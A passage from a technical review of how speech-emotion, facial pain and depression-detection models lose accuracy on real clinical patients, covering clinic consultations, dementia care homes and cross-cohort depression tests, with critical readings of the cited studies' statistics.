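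Labels this noisy would lower any score, but they can't explain a score of zero. When a panel splits four to two, a rater picked at random from it matches the label two times in three. The noise also doesn't account for SenseVoice's results on the better-rated clips. Of the 39 clips with a kappa of at least 0.2, ten were labeled sad, fearful, surprised or angry, and SenseVoice recognized none of them. On the other 26 clips it got 15 right, the same number as always answering "neutral" would have.

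It is unclear from the labels whether the models missed distress or something vaguer. The six categories did not include pain or worry, which must be common in a spine clinic, so a rater who heard either had to call it fear, sadness or neutral. The raters had also qualified on acted clips from ESD and CASIA. A rater who expects sadness to sound as it does in those corpora may label a subdued patient neutral, and a model that makes the same mistake is then scored as correct. Nobody compared the labels with what patients said they felt.

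The way the researchers cut the clips is another possible cause. To preserve context, they kept the doctor's reply after each patient's or relative's turn, and the microphone was on the doctor. The clips lasted about 18 seconds, compared with about three seconds in CASIA and ESD. The models gave one output for each clip, and the doctor's calm voice may have affected it.

Yeung and colleagues suggest that models trained mostly on other languages mistake Mandarin's tones for emotional changes in pitch. This probably doesn't explain SenseVoice's errors, because it was trained on a large amount of Chinese and reached 70.0% on CASIA's acted Mandarin. They also suggest that patients speak less expressively than actors, which fits the errors better because the models mostly predicted "neutral". *Multimodal Fusion with Pre-trained Models for Psychotherapy Outcome Prediction from Emotional Dynamics*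 (2026) describes the same difficulty in psychotherapy, where patients may suppress an emotion or show one in their voice that doesn't match their words.

The study is also limited as a guide to clinics in general because it covers one department of one hospital and excluded people with a psychological illness. Speakers may also have held back their feelings because they had agreed to let the hospital record them for educational videos on social media.

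The paper gives conflicting accuracy figures for patients and relatives. In the text, SenseVoice is right about 61.3% of patients and 61.8% of relatives, but in the subgroup table the figures are 51.6% and 70.6%. The table is more likely to be correct because it fits the number of neutral clips the paper reports for each group. In both versions, SenseVoice identified none of the patients' non-neutral emotions (12 clips in the text, 15 implied by the table), which is the result that matters most to a clinic. The three happy speakers it identified were all relatives.

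### Acted and natural speech in other tests

An earlier test in a Taipei dermatology clinic had a similar outcome. In *Speech Emotion Recognition Applied to Real-World Medical Consultation*, Huang, Huang and colleagues trained a network on staged Mandarin conversations between people with acting experience, then tested it on 869 segments from 11 consultations. The network sorted activation and valence into three levels each. Its accuracy for activation fell from 0.59 on the staged speech to 0.24 in the clinic, which is worse than guessing among three levels. It tended to rate excited speech as calmer than it was.

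The network had little ability to recognize valence even on the staged corpus, where its macro recall was 0.30, slightly below the 0.33 expected from guessing. Its accuracy was still about 0.58 on both the staged corpus and the clinic consultations, because most segments were neutral in valence and the network mostly predicted "neutral". That is enough to keep accuracy steady wherever neutral speech is common, so the similar accuracies are not evidence that the model transfers well.

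Researchers have long known that speech-emotion models lose accuracy on a new corpus. Schuller and colleagues first published their six-database comparison in 2010, and the scores varied so much between pairs of databases that they tried several ways of normalising the features to reduce the variation. *SETEAB* (2026) introduces a network designed to transfer better and compares it with three others, training each on one of four English corpora and testing it on another. The new network came first in 7 of the 12 pairings, but its average accuracy was only 37.53%.

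Audio-language models, which are large language models that accept sound as well as text, have partly changed this picture. In *VoxEmo*, Zhang, Chou and colleagues (2026) tested two of them on 35 corpora in 15 languages. They fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio on one English corpus at a time, then tested it on that corpus and three others. The scores are macro F1, in percent.

| Tested on | Trained on the same corpus | Trained on one of the other three |
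|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D (acted) | 91.1 | 76.8 to 86.6 |
| IEMOCAP (acted conversations) | 82.4 | 68.1 to 81.6 |
| MELD (television) | 39.3 | 24.7 to 30.8 |
| MSP-Podcast (podcasts) | 29.2 | 25.8 to 34.1 |

The kind of speech in the test affected scores far more than whether the model had trained on the same corpus. Qwen2-Audio did badly on podcasts even after training on them, but did well on acted speech after training on television dialogue. Across all 35 corpora, it averaged 66.0 on acted speech and 40.1 on speech from podcasts, television and online media after fine-tuning.

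Some of that gap has other causes. MELD has seven emotions and MSP-Podcast has eight, while IEMOCAP has only four, which makes the natural corpora harder. Three of the acted corpora have only one or two speakers, so the same voices appear in training and test. The developers of Qwen2-Audio have not disclosed its training data, which may include some of the test clips. The other model, Audio Flamingo 3, did not transfer as well. Fine-tuning it on a different corpus improved on its untuned score in only 3 of 12 pairings and lowered the score in all six pairings tested on television or podcast speech.

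Audio-language models also need a prompt, and its wording can change between the laboratory and the clinic. Without fine-tuning, Qwen2-Audio scored more than 20 points higher with its best prompt than with its worst on 11 corpora. Asking it to transcribe the speech first lowered the score on 22 of the 28 acted corpora, by as much as 46.7 points, probably because actors say the same sentences in every emotion, so the words don't help identify the emotion. The same request raised the score on six of the seven natural corpora. A developer who chose a prompt by testing it on acted speech would therefore often choose the wrong one for a consultation.

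### Audio-language models on clinical speech

*CBT-Audio* (Hu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open audio-language models on recordings of cognitive behavioural therapy. The models rated the patient's distress from 1 to 5 in 1,802 turns of speech. The best result came from Gemma-4-E4B with both the audio and the transcript. Its ratings were off by 0.72 points on average, and 90.0% were within one point of the label. Adding audio to the transcript reduced the error in eight of the ten models, and the improvement was statistically significant in four.

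These results are encouraging about what voice can add, but they come from role-plays and case demonstrations on YouTube, with no real patients. Being within one level is also a lenient standard on a five-point scale, since a model that always answered 3 would meet it on every turn labelled 2, 3 or 4. The labels came from another audio model, OpenAI's GPT-audio, so a high score could partly mean that the two models share the same biases. To check the labels, five experts rated 194 clips. Their consensus was within one level of the label on 81.4% of them, and the ten models ranked in much the same order when scored against the experts. The experts agreed with each other only moderately (0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa).

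Real distress calls are harder to obtain. *Speech-based Psychological Crisis Assessment using LLMs* (Chiba, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used 154 calls from a Chinese support hotline, about 100 hours in total. Two experts had graded each call as no crisis, low crisis, or medium-to-high crisis. They were judging risk, which involves emotion but is a different target.

An audio-language model fine-tuned on the recordings reached a macro F1 of 0.551. A language model fine-tuned to grade transcripts reached 0.802 when a speech model had added notes such as "trembling voice, obvious sobbing" to the text, and 0.761 without the notes. Most of the performance therefore came from the words, and the gain from the notes was smaller than the typical variation between the five rounds of cross-validation.

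Those figures come from one hotline. The researchers kept all the parts of a call on the same side of the split, but they did not test the system on another service. The transcripts may also contain a shortcut like the one in DAIC-WOZ, because an operator who suspects a crisis presumably asks different questions, and a model could base its grade on those questions. The researchers removed the operator's voice for one of the simpler comparison models, but they describe no such step for the text model, whose prompt refers to the hotline dialogue.

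### Training on several corpora

Training on many corpora is an obvious remedy if one is too narrow. The evidence suggests that this improves recognition on average but can worsen it for particular emotions. *Distilled HuBERT for Mobile Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) added acted clips from CREMA-D to a small model's training data and tested the model on held-out IEMOCAP speakers. Overall F1 rose and varied less between speakers. But CREMA-D's actors perform sadness with great intensity, and after training on them the model more often confused IEMOCAP's quieter sadness with neutral speech. In a hospital, the poorer recognition of sadness would outweigh these gains.

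Another approach is to share most of a model between corpora and let a small part adapt to each. *Appraisal Dimensions Generalise Better than Emotion Labels for Cross-Age Affect Recognition* (2026), which is mainly about transfer between age groups, describes one such model, EmoNet, built from 84,181 recordings in 26 corpora. Its developers considered only corpora that label speech with emotion categories, so it is unclear whether the approach would work with corpora that rate emotion on scales.

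The way researchers combine raters' votes also affects how well a model transfers. The usual majority rule discards the minority's votes, which in the spine clinic would typically be two out of six. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) compares several rules by training on podcasts and testing on a different corpus, and reports better results with labels that keep every vote.

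SenseVoice is the largest trial of the idea. It was trained on about 300,000 hours of speech in five languages, labelled for emotion by a model initially trained on many academic corpora. The extra data appear to have helped on natural speech. SenseVoice's macro recall was 50.8% on MELD and 49.4% on MSP-Podcast, while EmoBox's models, which were trained directly on those corpora, scored 31.5% and 21.4%. However, SenseVoice scored 24.6% on the consultations in Shenzhen.

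Yeung and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on recordings from local clinics. This would take a lot of recording, since their own 65 speakers yielded only three angry clips and five fearful ones. Developers would also have to test the fine-tuned model on patients from somewhere else, because it would be a new model.

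## Facial-expression and pain models tested on older adults and neurological patients

Like speech models, face-analysis software can lose accuracy in a new setting. Illness adds another difficulty because it can change how the face moves. Parkinson's disease reduces facial movement, so a contented patient may look blank and seem depressed to an observer. Dementia can have the opposite effect. *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior* describes research in which patients with dementia showed stronger facial reactions to pain than controls did. A stroke or facial palsy can weaken one side of the face, making a smile or grimace lopsided.

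Wrinkles and looser skin change how a muscle movement looks, even in healthy older adults, yet most of the faces used to train these models are young. Taati, Muzammil and colleagues (2025) point out in *SynPAIN* that the participants in BP4D, a standard dataset of facial movements, were 18 to 29 years old, while the average age in long-term care is over 83. In hospitals, tubes, tape and oxygen masks can also cover the mouth, and a patient lying in bed seldom faces the camera.

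### From a misplaced point to a missed pain

Most of these programs work in stages. They find the face, place landmarks (points that mark the brows, eyelids, nose, lips and jaw), and often use the landmarks to straighten the image into a front view. They then estimate the strength of each action unit. Pain software commonly combines the action units into the Prkachin and Solomon Pain Index (PSPI):

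PSPI = brow lowering + the larger of cheek raising and lid tightening + the larger of nose wrinkling and upper-lip raising + eyes closed

Closed eyes count for 0 or 1 and every other movement for 0 to 5, so the total runs from 0 to 16.

Suppose a woman with severe dementia winces as a nurse turns her in bed. Her brow lowering and lid tightening are each 1 and everything else is 0, so her PSPI is 2, the lowest score at which the software sends an alert. But she has bags under her eyes, and the software places the lower-lid landmarks on the bags. It therefore measures her eyes as wide open and scores lid tightening as 0. Her total drops to 1, so the software reports "no pain" and the nurse receives no alert. The software could also mistake the creases beside her nose for nose wrinkling of strength 2 and send an alert while she rested comfortably.

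### Landmark errors in people with dementia

In 2019, Babak Taati's group in Toronto reported that programs for locating facial landmarks did worse on front views of older adults with dementia than on front views of cognitively healthy older adults. Asgarian, Zhao and colleagues, from the same group, extended the test to seven programs and to side views in *Limitations and Biases in Facial Landmark Detection* (2019). They used videos of 86 older adults, 44 of them cognitively healthy and 42 living in long-term care with dementia. Each person lay flat on a bed, and then a physiotherapist guided them through movements to find painful areas. The researchers chose eight front-view images per person, covering different levels of pain, and marked 68 landmarks on each image by hand.

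A program counted as successful on an image if its average error was at most 5% of the face's diagonal, or roughly a centimetre on a real face. The researchers then retrained four of the programs on images from the same dataset, always leaving out the person being tested. The table shows the share of images on which each program succeeded.

| Program | Healthy, as supplied | Dementia, as supplied | Healthy, retrained | Dementia, retrained |
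|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAM | 87.8% | 71.7% | 94.3% | 83.9% |
| CLNF | 71.9% | 63.4% | 87.8% | 75.9% |
| CFSS | 80.1% | 65.8% | 56.5% | 36.9% |
| FAN-2D | 81.5% | 61.9% | 96.0% | 90.2% |
| FAN-3D | 71.9% | 50.6% | – | – |
| MDM | 91.8% | 70.2% | – | – |
| PRNet | 76.1% | 64.3% | – | – |

All seven programs did worse on the people with dementia. On average, they failed on 36% of the images of people with dementia and 20% of the images of healthy people. The gap was larger around the mouth, eyes and nose than at the brows and jaw. This matters for pain software because most of the PSPI pain score comes from the eyes, nose and upper lip. FAN-2D placed the nose landmarks correctly in 83.5% of the healthy group's images and 63.4% of the dementia group's.

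Asgarian and colleagues conclude that retraining helps both people with dementia and healthy people but cannot reduce the gap between them, though their figures are mixed. The gap in failure rates shrank from 20 percentage points to 6 for FAN-2D and from 16 to 10 for AAM, but it grew for CLNF and CFSS. (CFSS got worse for both groups, perhaps because the new training set was so small.) FAN-2D's failure rate fell from 38% to 10% on images of people with dementia and from 18% to 4% on images of healthy people. Because the rate fell proportionally more for healthy people, an image of someone with dementia went from about twice as likely to fail to about two and a half times as likely.

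The retrained scores are also in-domain results, because the programs were trained on images with the same beds, cameras and lighting as the test images. These would be different in another care home. We also can't attribute the whole gap to dementia, because among the 95 people in this dataset whose pain was later scored, those with dementia were on average seven years older than the healthy group.

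Camera angle seems to have mattered more than diagnosis. On side views, the four programs tested succeeded on 35% to 45% of images of healthy people and 22% to 37% of images of people with dementia. The side-view test used only 25 landmarks, so the comparison with front views is approximate.

### A pain model built for dementia

The Toronto group later built a pain model for these patients, described in *Unobtrusive Pain Monitoring in Older Adults with Dementia* (Rezaei, Moturu and colleagues, 2021). They trained it on videos of 48 people with severe dementia and 47 cognitively healthy older adults, plus a public dataset of 25 people with shoulder injuries. Trained coders had scored the videos for PSPI frame by frame.

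The model compares each frame with a neutral frame of the same person and estimates the change, so permanent features such as wrinkles or a drooping cheek largely cancel out. When the researchers instead trained the model on pairs of frames from different people, its correlation with the coders' scores fell from 0.48 to 0.32 in the dementia group.

The network has a separate output for each group of participants. Rezaei and colleagues tested every output on every group, always using people who had been left out of training. These are the correlations with the coders' scores for single frames.

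| Tested on | Output trained on dementia | Output trained on healthy older adults | Output trained on shoulder patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with dementia | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Healthy older adults | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Shoulder patients | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

Performance varied widely between patient groups but hardly at all between the three outputs. The outputs share a network that was trained on all three groups, however, so the table doesn't show how a model trained only on shoulder patients would do in a care home. The ready-made programs give a better idea of that. OpenFace, a free tool for measuring action units, had a correlation of only 0.18 in both older groups. The researchers also tried FaceReader, a commercial program, but left out its results because they were too poor to serve as a comparison.

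How well the new model works for people with dementia depends on the measure. *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior* reports a single-frame AUC of 0.86 for people with dementia and 0.85 for those without, which suggests no gap. But at the alert threshold, the F1 was 0.30 with dementia and 0.48 without. Unlike the AUC, F1 depends on the threshold and on how many frames show pain. Frames of people with dementia may also be harder to classify, since a second human coder scored 0.74 on them and 0.90 on the others. Taking the highest estimate in each 20-second window raised the model's F1 to 0.63 with dementia and 0.75 without, and raised its correlation with the coders in the dementia group to 0.82.

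Two features of the test made the task easier than it would be in a care home. The researchers discarded 35% of the frames of older adults because the software found no face or because the head was turned so far that misplaced landmarks badly distorted the straightened image. A monitor on a bedroom wall would miss those moments. The researchers also used neutral reference frames that human coders had already scored as free of pain. In practice, staff would take the reference photograph when a resident arrived, and if the resident was in constant pain, the model would subtract some of the pain it was supposed to detect.

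To address the shortage of older faces, Taati and colleagues used a commercial image generator to produce 10,710 images of young and old faces. Adding the old faces to the training data improved average precision on real patients by 2.4 percentage points. *LiLAW* (2025), which combines these images with a method for weighting training examples by difficulty, reports results by group. The AUC rose from 0.763 to 0.803 for healthy older adults but barely changed for people with dementia (0.787 before, 0.784 after). The image prompts specified age, ethnicity and expression but not illness, which may explain why results for people with dementia did not improve.

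### Live tests and a tool already on sale

Stopyn, Moturu and colleagues (2025) ran the first live test of the Toronto system in a laboratory, reported in *Real-time evaluation of an automated computer vision system to monitor pain behavior*. Older volunteers completed three safe heat or cold tasks while the system processed their faces. It performed better when expressions were more intense, and better for women than for men. Taati and colleagues describe this as an external validation, which it was in the sense that the system was tested on new people. But all 65 were cognitively healthy, with an average age of 72, so the result can't be extended to people with severe dementia. The group was also evaluating the system in four nursing homes in Saskatchewan in 2025.

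Hospital studies are at an earlier stage. Tarkhan, Bijani and colleagues (*Facial Expression-based Pain Detection*, 2026) developed a system on 50 patients recovering from surgery in one teaching hospital, again with a personal baseline. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (*Automatic pain assessment from facial action units in ICU patients*, 2026) recorded 61 intensive-care patients because they doubted that the PSPI's fixed list of movements suits faces altered by serious illness. A review, *Artificial Intelligence for Patient-Reported Outcomes in Oncology*, cites an F1 of 0.77 for a model designed for critically ill patients, much higher than for general-purpose tools. A University of Virginia team hopes to help people with dementia and intubated patients, but it had not yet tested its model in a clinic when Cole (*Beyond the Pain Scale*, 2026) reported on it in September.

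Care homes already use PainChek, a commercial app, on a large scale. Staff use it to film a resident's face for three seconds. *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor* draws on 2.1 million PainChek assessments of 89,230 nursing-home residents in Australia, New Zealand and the UK between 2018 and 2023.

The PainChek app automatically checks the resident's face for nine signs of pain, and the carer then answers 33 yes-or-no questions about the resident's voice, movement, behaviour, activity and body. Each sign present adds one point. *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients* gives the bands as 0–6 for no pain, 7–11 for mild, 12–15 for moderate and 16–42 for severe. A resident who showed all nine facial signs would therefore be rated as having only mild pain unless the carer recorded at least three other signs.

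Most of the evidence for PainChek comes from comparing the whole app with the Abbey Pain Scale, a checklist that an observer fills in. In *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool* (Mak, Burack and colleagues, 2025), two raters assessed 103 residents of US nursing homes, each using one of the tools without knowing the other's result. They agreed in 92.7% of cases of no pain, 75% of moderate pain and 83.3% of severe pain, but only 69.1% of mild pain, which staff are probably most likely to overlook. Two of the five researchers work for PainChek, and the company says it needed the evidence for an application to the US Food and Drug Administration.

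*Evaluation of the Psychometric Properties of PainChek® in UK Aged Care Residents* (Babicova, Cross and colleagues, 2021), an earlier British test, collected 302 paired assessments from only 22 residents. In the general-hospital evaluation, one rater completed both PainChek and the Abbey scale for the same patient, so agreement between the two scores partly reflects one person's opinion. A second rater independently repeated the PainChek assessment, which is a fairer check. More fundamentally, agreement between the full PainChek score and another checklist reveals little about the camera's facial analysis, because a carer supplies most of the possible points.

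### The same face as input and reference standard

For most patients, the reference standard for pain is self-report. *Faces of Pain in Dementia* explains that self-report is often unreliable in advanced dementia, so clinicians have to rely on observation. The PSPI scores used to train and test the Toronto model came from coders who watched the same faces the software analyzed. Good test performance therefore shows that the model can reproduce the coders' ratings, but not whether the person was in pain.

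Testing a model against coders' ratings of faces can hide the pain that both miss. Suppose that 100 residents are in pain, but 30 of them have faces too stiff to show it. The coders mark 70 as in pain, and the model agrees with them about all 100. Its measured sensitivity is 100%, even though it detected pain in only 70% of the residents. Adding a second coder wouldn't reveal the problem. In the Toronto data, two coders' scores for the same frames correlated at 0.91, which is good evidence that people can measure facial movement consistently, but not that a person with a still face is comfortable.

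Checklists such as the Abbey scale reduce the circularity by including sounds and body movements as well as the face. Intensive care allows a more independent check, because some patients there can describe their pain and others can't. *Validation of the Nociception Level Index for the Detection of Nociception*, a protocol for testing a monitor that does not use the face, uses self-report as the reference standard in the group that can give it. It also uses an observer's scale in both groups, so the researchers can compare the two measures in the first group. Researchers could test face models in the same way, but they would have to assume that the faces of patients who can describe their pain resemble those of patients who can't. The stronger pain reactions seen in dementia are a reason to doubt this.

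Another option is to compare scores at rest with scores during a movement that should hurt. No one has to judge the face, but effort and fear also cause grimaces, and moving a patient changes the camera angle.

There is nonetheless a good case for using such tools. Taati and colleagues note that the under-treatment of pain in dementia is well documented, and that untreated pain may cause agitation and aggression. Kunz, Seuss and colleagues (*Problems of video-based pain detection in patients with dementia*, 2017) argue that the ideal observer would be well trained and would watch the patient continuously, which no care home can afford. According to Stopyn and colleagues, regular use of observation scales improves pain care, but homes lack the staff to keep it up. A care home should therefore compare the software with its current practice. On a short-staffed night that may be no assessment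 at all, in which case a tool that misses 30% of pain could still do a lot of good.

The comparison also has to include false alarms. A monitor that checks for pain every 20 seconds makes 4,320 assessments a day, and if it were wrong about 1% of pain-free windows, it would raise up to 43 false alarms a day per resident. Berge, Vahia and colleagues warn that over-treatment, like under-treatment, leads to inactivity and greater dependence on care. An alert is thus a reasonable prompt for a nurse to examine someone, but a poor basis for giving a drug. If staff began to assume that residents were comfortable whenever there was no alert, those with still faces could end up worse off than before.

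### Emotion labels across databases and age groups

Recognizing emotions is harder than detecting pain, where software can start from a short list of movements that researchers have linked to pain. Emotion-recognition programs are often wrong even on faces unaffected by disease. *A Cross-Corpus Evaluation on Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expressions* (2026) tested AFFDEX, a widely used commercial program, on 250 clips from five databases of spontaneous expressions. AFFDEX classified 34.4% of the clips correctly, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and its accuracy on individual databases ranged from 30% to 42%.

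Most of that success came from happy clips. AFFDEX recognised 94% of them but only 16% of the fearful clips and 14% of the sad ones, and it labelled about three in five clips of fear and disgust as happiness. Only 35.6% of the clips it labelled happy were correct. Its happiness score depended mainly on raised lip corners, so it would probably label a patient who smiles in pain as happy. Many of the volunteers in *Smiling in Pain* smiled while in pain. Some of the apparent errors may be due to wrong labels in the databases, since most of them used films to provoke the emotions and people do laugh at disgusting films. The databases recorded age too inconsistently for a comparison of older and younger faces.

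Models might work better if they predicted how a person judges a situation instead of naming her emotion. Appraisal theories hold that emotions arise from these judgments: whether the situation is unexpected, whether it is pleasant, whether it helps her get what she wants, and whether she can cope with it. Fournier, Alisamir and colleagues (2024), in *THERADIA WoZ*, built a corpus on this idea. They filmed 52 healthy older adults and nine people with mild cognitive impairment doing memory and attention exercises on a computer, helped by an animated assistant that a researcher secretly controlled. In April 2026, *Appraisal Dimensions Generalise Better than Emotion Labels for Cross-Age Affect Recognition* added 52 young adults with an average age of 21. The task, language and equipment stayed the same, so little changed except the participants.

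Annotators rated 2,735 clips of the older group and 1,496 of the young adults for emotion labels such as "frustrated" and for the four appraisals plus arousal. The models combined voice, words and video. They were tested on held-out people of the same age group. In the older group, their average concordance was 0.37 for the five labels common to both corpora and 0.56 for the appraisals. For the young adults, the averages were 0.25 and 0.37.

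For tests across age groups, the study reports Bayes factors comparing the hypothesis that the model did better than chance with the hypothesis that its score was too close to zero to matter. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the results are under one hypothesis than under the other.

| What the model predicted | Trained on older, tested on young | Trained on young, tested on older |
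|---|---|---|
| Emotion labels | 19 to 1 for chance | 2 to 1 for better than chance |
| Appraisals, one rating per clip | 57 to 1 for better than chance | 14 to 1 for better than chance |
| Appraisals, rated continuously | 23 to 1 for better than chance | 14 to 1 for better than chance |

The label models dropped to chance when trained on older adults and tested on young adults. The abstract states that this happened across age groups, but odds of 2 to 1 are too weak to settle the result of the reverse test. The title's claim that appraisals generalise better also needs qualifying, because labels and appraisals lost a similar amount when the training data changed. The analysis found odds of more than 1,000 to 1 against the labels having lost more, and they ended near zero because they had started lower. Appraisals are still the better choice for a developer, since a model that starts with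 a higher score can lose more and remain useful. Training on both age groups together, the obvious remedy, was no better than training on the group being tested.

The study is less informative about faces than about older and younger people in general. Among the young adults, the words alone predicted the labels about twice as well as the video did (0.25 against 0.13). The appraisals were the annotators' guesses about how a participant judged the situation, so they have the same weakness as any observer's label. The corpus includes only nine cognitively impaired participants, too few to show whether either kind of model works for the patients who most need the exercises.

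## Depression models tested in a second cohort

Depression has a better reference standard than pain in dementia, because most patients can describe how they feel and a clinician can interview them. But few developers have tested their depression models on patients from elsewhere. For *Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning*, Muntean-Codrea, Nemeș and colleagues (2026) searched three databases in March 2026 for models that use only the voice. They included 34 studies, which contained 37 evaluations of a model on a dataset, all but one of them for depression. The median evaluation had 118 people, and 13 had fewer than 100. Researchers tested a trained model on a second, independently collected dataset in only 12 of the evaluations (32%).

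Nine of those 12 evaluations trained a model on one existing corpus and tested it on another. The other three used an independent clinical cohort with prospectively collected data, which is stronger evidence. No evaluation had run a finished model on patients as they arrived, before anyone knew their diagnosis. Only three of the 37 evaluations took place in an active clinical or community setting.

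External validation is probably even rarer in the field as a whole, since Muntean-Codrea and colleagues excluded much of the weaker work. They left out 32 evaluations that had not kept each speaker's segments on one side of the train-test split. They also required a clinician's assessment as the label, which ruled out DAIC-WOZ and other corpora labelled only by questionnaire. Their search did not cover the main archive of speech conferences, so the count is incomplete. The median AUC was 0.86 among the 16 evaluations that reported one. However, most of the 37 included evaluations tested models only on data from the dataset used to develop them, so a clinic can't expect that figure from its own patients.

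### Faces from a German trial and American interviews

Sadeghi, Richer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?*, trained facial models on each of two very different cohorts and tested them on the other. The first cohort was 256 participants in a German trial of a smartphone training programme for depression. Half had a depressive disorder and half were healthy, according to a SCID-5 interview. A phone filmed them while they viewed recordings of themselves and words such as "hopeless" or "happy", and again while they did exercises with negative and positive statements. Depending on their group, they answered the statements aloud, made an "anti-depressive" facial expression, did both, or matched geometric shapes as a sham treatment.

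The second cohort was E-DAIC, with 275 American interviews and labels from the PHQ-8. Women made up 69% of the trial participants and 38% of the interviewees. Half the trial participants were depressed, compared with 24% of the interviewees. The language, task and reference standard also differed. The software was nearly the same, as both cohorts used a version of the program OpenFace to measure facial movements, head position and gaze. In DAIC-WOZ, text models could use Ellie's follow-up questions as a shortcut. Facial models don't receive those questions as input, although people's faces may react to them. The German Research Foundation, a public body, funded the study.

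Sadeghi and colleagues chose seven combinations of phase and treatment group from the trial and built or tested a model on each. The table gives the range across the seven. Severity means the PHQ-8 score, and the AUCs for the trial use the SCID-5 diagnosis as the label.

| Trained on | Tested on | Severity (concordance) | Depressed or not (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial, everyone | Interviews | −0.03 to 0.15 | 0.55 to 0.70 |
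| Trial, 80% of participants | Interviews | 0.01 to 0.21 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| Interviews | Interviews | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Interviews | Trial, the other 20% | 0.04 to 0.26 | 0.57 to 1.00 |
| Trial, 80% of participants | Trial, the other 20% | 0.03 to 0.28 | 0.36 to 0.78 |

The models could barely predict depression severity in either cohort, and testing them in the other cohort made little difference. Models trained on the trial mostly failed on the interviews. Even the one with the highest concordance, 0.21, was off by an average of 8.87 points on a 24-point scale. But the model trained on interviews reached a concordance of only 0.08 on other interviews. In the other direction, models trained on interviews averaged 0.15 on trial participants, compared with 0.13 for the trial's own models.

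Yes-or-no classification looks better, but its best result may be partly due to chance. A model trained on all the trial participants in the watching phase had the highest AUC on the interviews, 0.70. This was the best of seven results on the same 56 interviewees, 17 of whom were depressed. With a sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.54 to 0.86, before accounting for the choice of the best result. The seven averaged 0.62, and if they were all equally good, one could easily have reached 0.70 by chance. When the researchers trained the same configuration on 80% of the participants, its AUC dropped to 0.57. Losing a fifth of the training data should not lower the AUC that much, so the drop is another sign of noise.

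Sadeghi and colleagues also repeated the classification with a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more as the label in both cohorts. The average AUC for models trained on the whole trial and tested on the interviews barely changed (0.62 before, 0.64 after), but with AUCs this low and only 56 people to test on, even a large difference between labels could go unnoticed. In the trial, the PHQ-8 label differed from the diagnosis for one person in five: 31 of the 128 healthy participants scored 10 or more, and 20 of the 127 depressed participants with a score were below 10. A study of pregnant women, described in the next section, compares two questionnaires more directly. The interview labels may also contain errors. The paper defines depression in E-DAIC as a score of 10 or more, yet its summary table lists 20 people with such scores among the 209 classed as not depressed.

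A program can also measure a face fairly well in new patients but be of little use as a test for depression. In *Capturing omega sign in the clinical assessment of depression by deep learning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the omega sign, a pattern of forehead wrinkles that Darwin associated with grief. Their detector was about 95% accurate in cross-validation. A version trained only on photos from the internet was still 85.5% accurate on the researchers' own photos of patients and controls in Hong Kong. But the detector found the sign in only 24.3% of people with a history of depression, compared with 16.0% of controls. It would have a macro recall of 54% as a test for depression, and better detection of the wrinkles might not raise that much.

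### A perfect ranking with everyone on one side of the threshold

One of the models trained on interviews reached an AUC of 1.00 on trial participants but a macro F1 of 0.33. This is possible because the AUC doesn't depend on the classification threshold. For example, a model might give six depressed people probabilities of depression between 31% and 42%, and six healthy people probabilities between 12% and 28%. Every depressed person scores higher than every healthy person, so the AUC is 1.00. But with a threshold of 50%, the model classifies all 12 as healthy, which gives a macro F1 of 0.33.

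The model labels everyone healthy, so its sensitivity and F1 for depression are both zero. It correctly identifies every healthy person, but only half the people it labels healthy are healthy, so its F1 for that class is 0.67. The average of the two F1 scores is 0.33, which matches the study's figure. Sadeghi and colleagues attribute the failure to the training data. Fewer than a quarter of the interviewees were depressed, so the model learned to give low probabilities and kept doing so in a group where half the people were depressed.

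Some models trained on the trial and tested on the interviews seem to have made the opposite error, classifying everyone as depressed. Five of the 28 tests had a macro F1 of 0.23, the score a model would get by classifying all 56 interviewees as depressed. One of the five had an AUC of 0.66. These models had learned from a cohort in which about half the people were depressed. A clinic that installed one would get an alert for nearly every patient.

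In the invented example, a clinic could fix the problem by lowering the threshold to 30%. To find that threshold, it would first have to diagnose a sample of its own patients, then check that the threshold worked on further patients.

The perfect ranking is also weak evidence. It came from a test set of 12 people, and if one depressed person had scored lowest instead, the AUC would have been 0.83 rather than 1.00. A model trained on the trial itself had an AUC of 0.47 on the same participants. The researchers had also chosen four of the seven configurations because they gave the strongest signal within the trial, in an analysis that included the people later used for testing. The trial's test sets had 13 people or fewer, except for one pooled configuration with about 50, where the interview model's AUC was 0.57.

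### Whether similar settings explain transfer

Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that transfer depends mainly on how closely the two recording contexts match. They expect models from the watching phase to transfer better than models from the exercises, because watching a screen resembles the parts of an interview in which a person sits and listens. Their results give this plausible idea little support. This table averages their figures for the three watching configurations and the four exercise configurations. The trial's AUCs use SCID-5 labels.

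| Test | Watching | Exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Severity, whole trial to interviews (concordance) | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Severity, 80% of trial to interviews (concordance) | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Severity, interviews to trial (concordance) | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Depressed or not, whole trial to interviews (AUC) | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Depressed or not, 80% of trial to interviews (AUC) | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Depressed or not, interviews to trial (AUC) | 0.75 | 0.78 |

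The watching phase did better in two comparisons and worse in four, and all the differences are small for samples of this size.

The variation between groups in the watching phase roughly indicates how much chance affects the results. According to the paper, the four treatment groups did the same thing in this phase and differed only in the exercises that came later. When the researchers trained and tested a separate severity model within each group, concordance was 0.31, 0.28, 0.17 and 0.00, and it fell to 0.04 when they pooled everyone. They attribute the fall to mixing different contexts, but the context in this phase was the same for every group, so chance is the likelier explanation for both the 0.31 and the 0.00.

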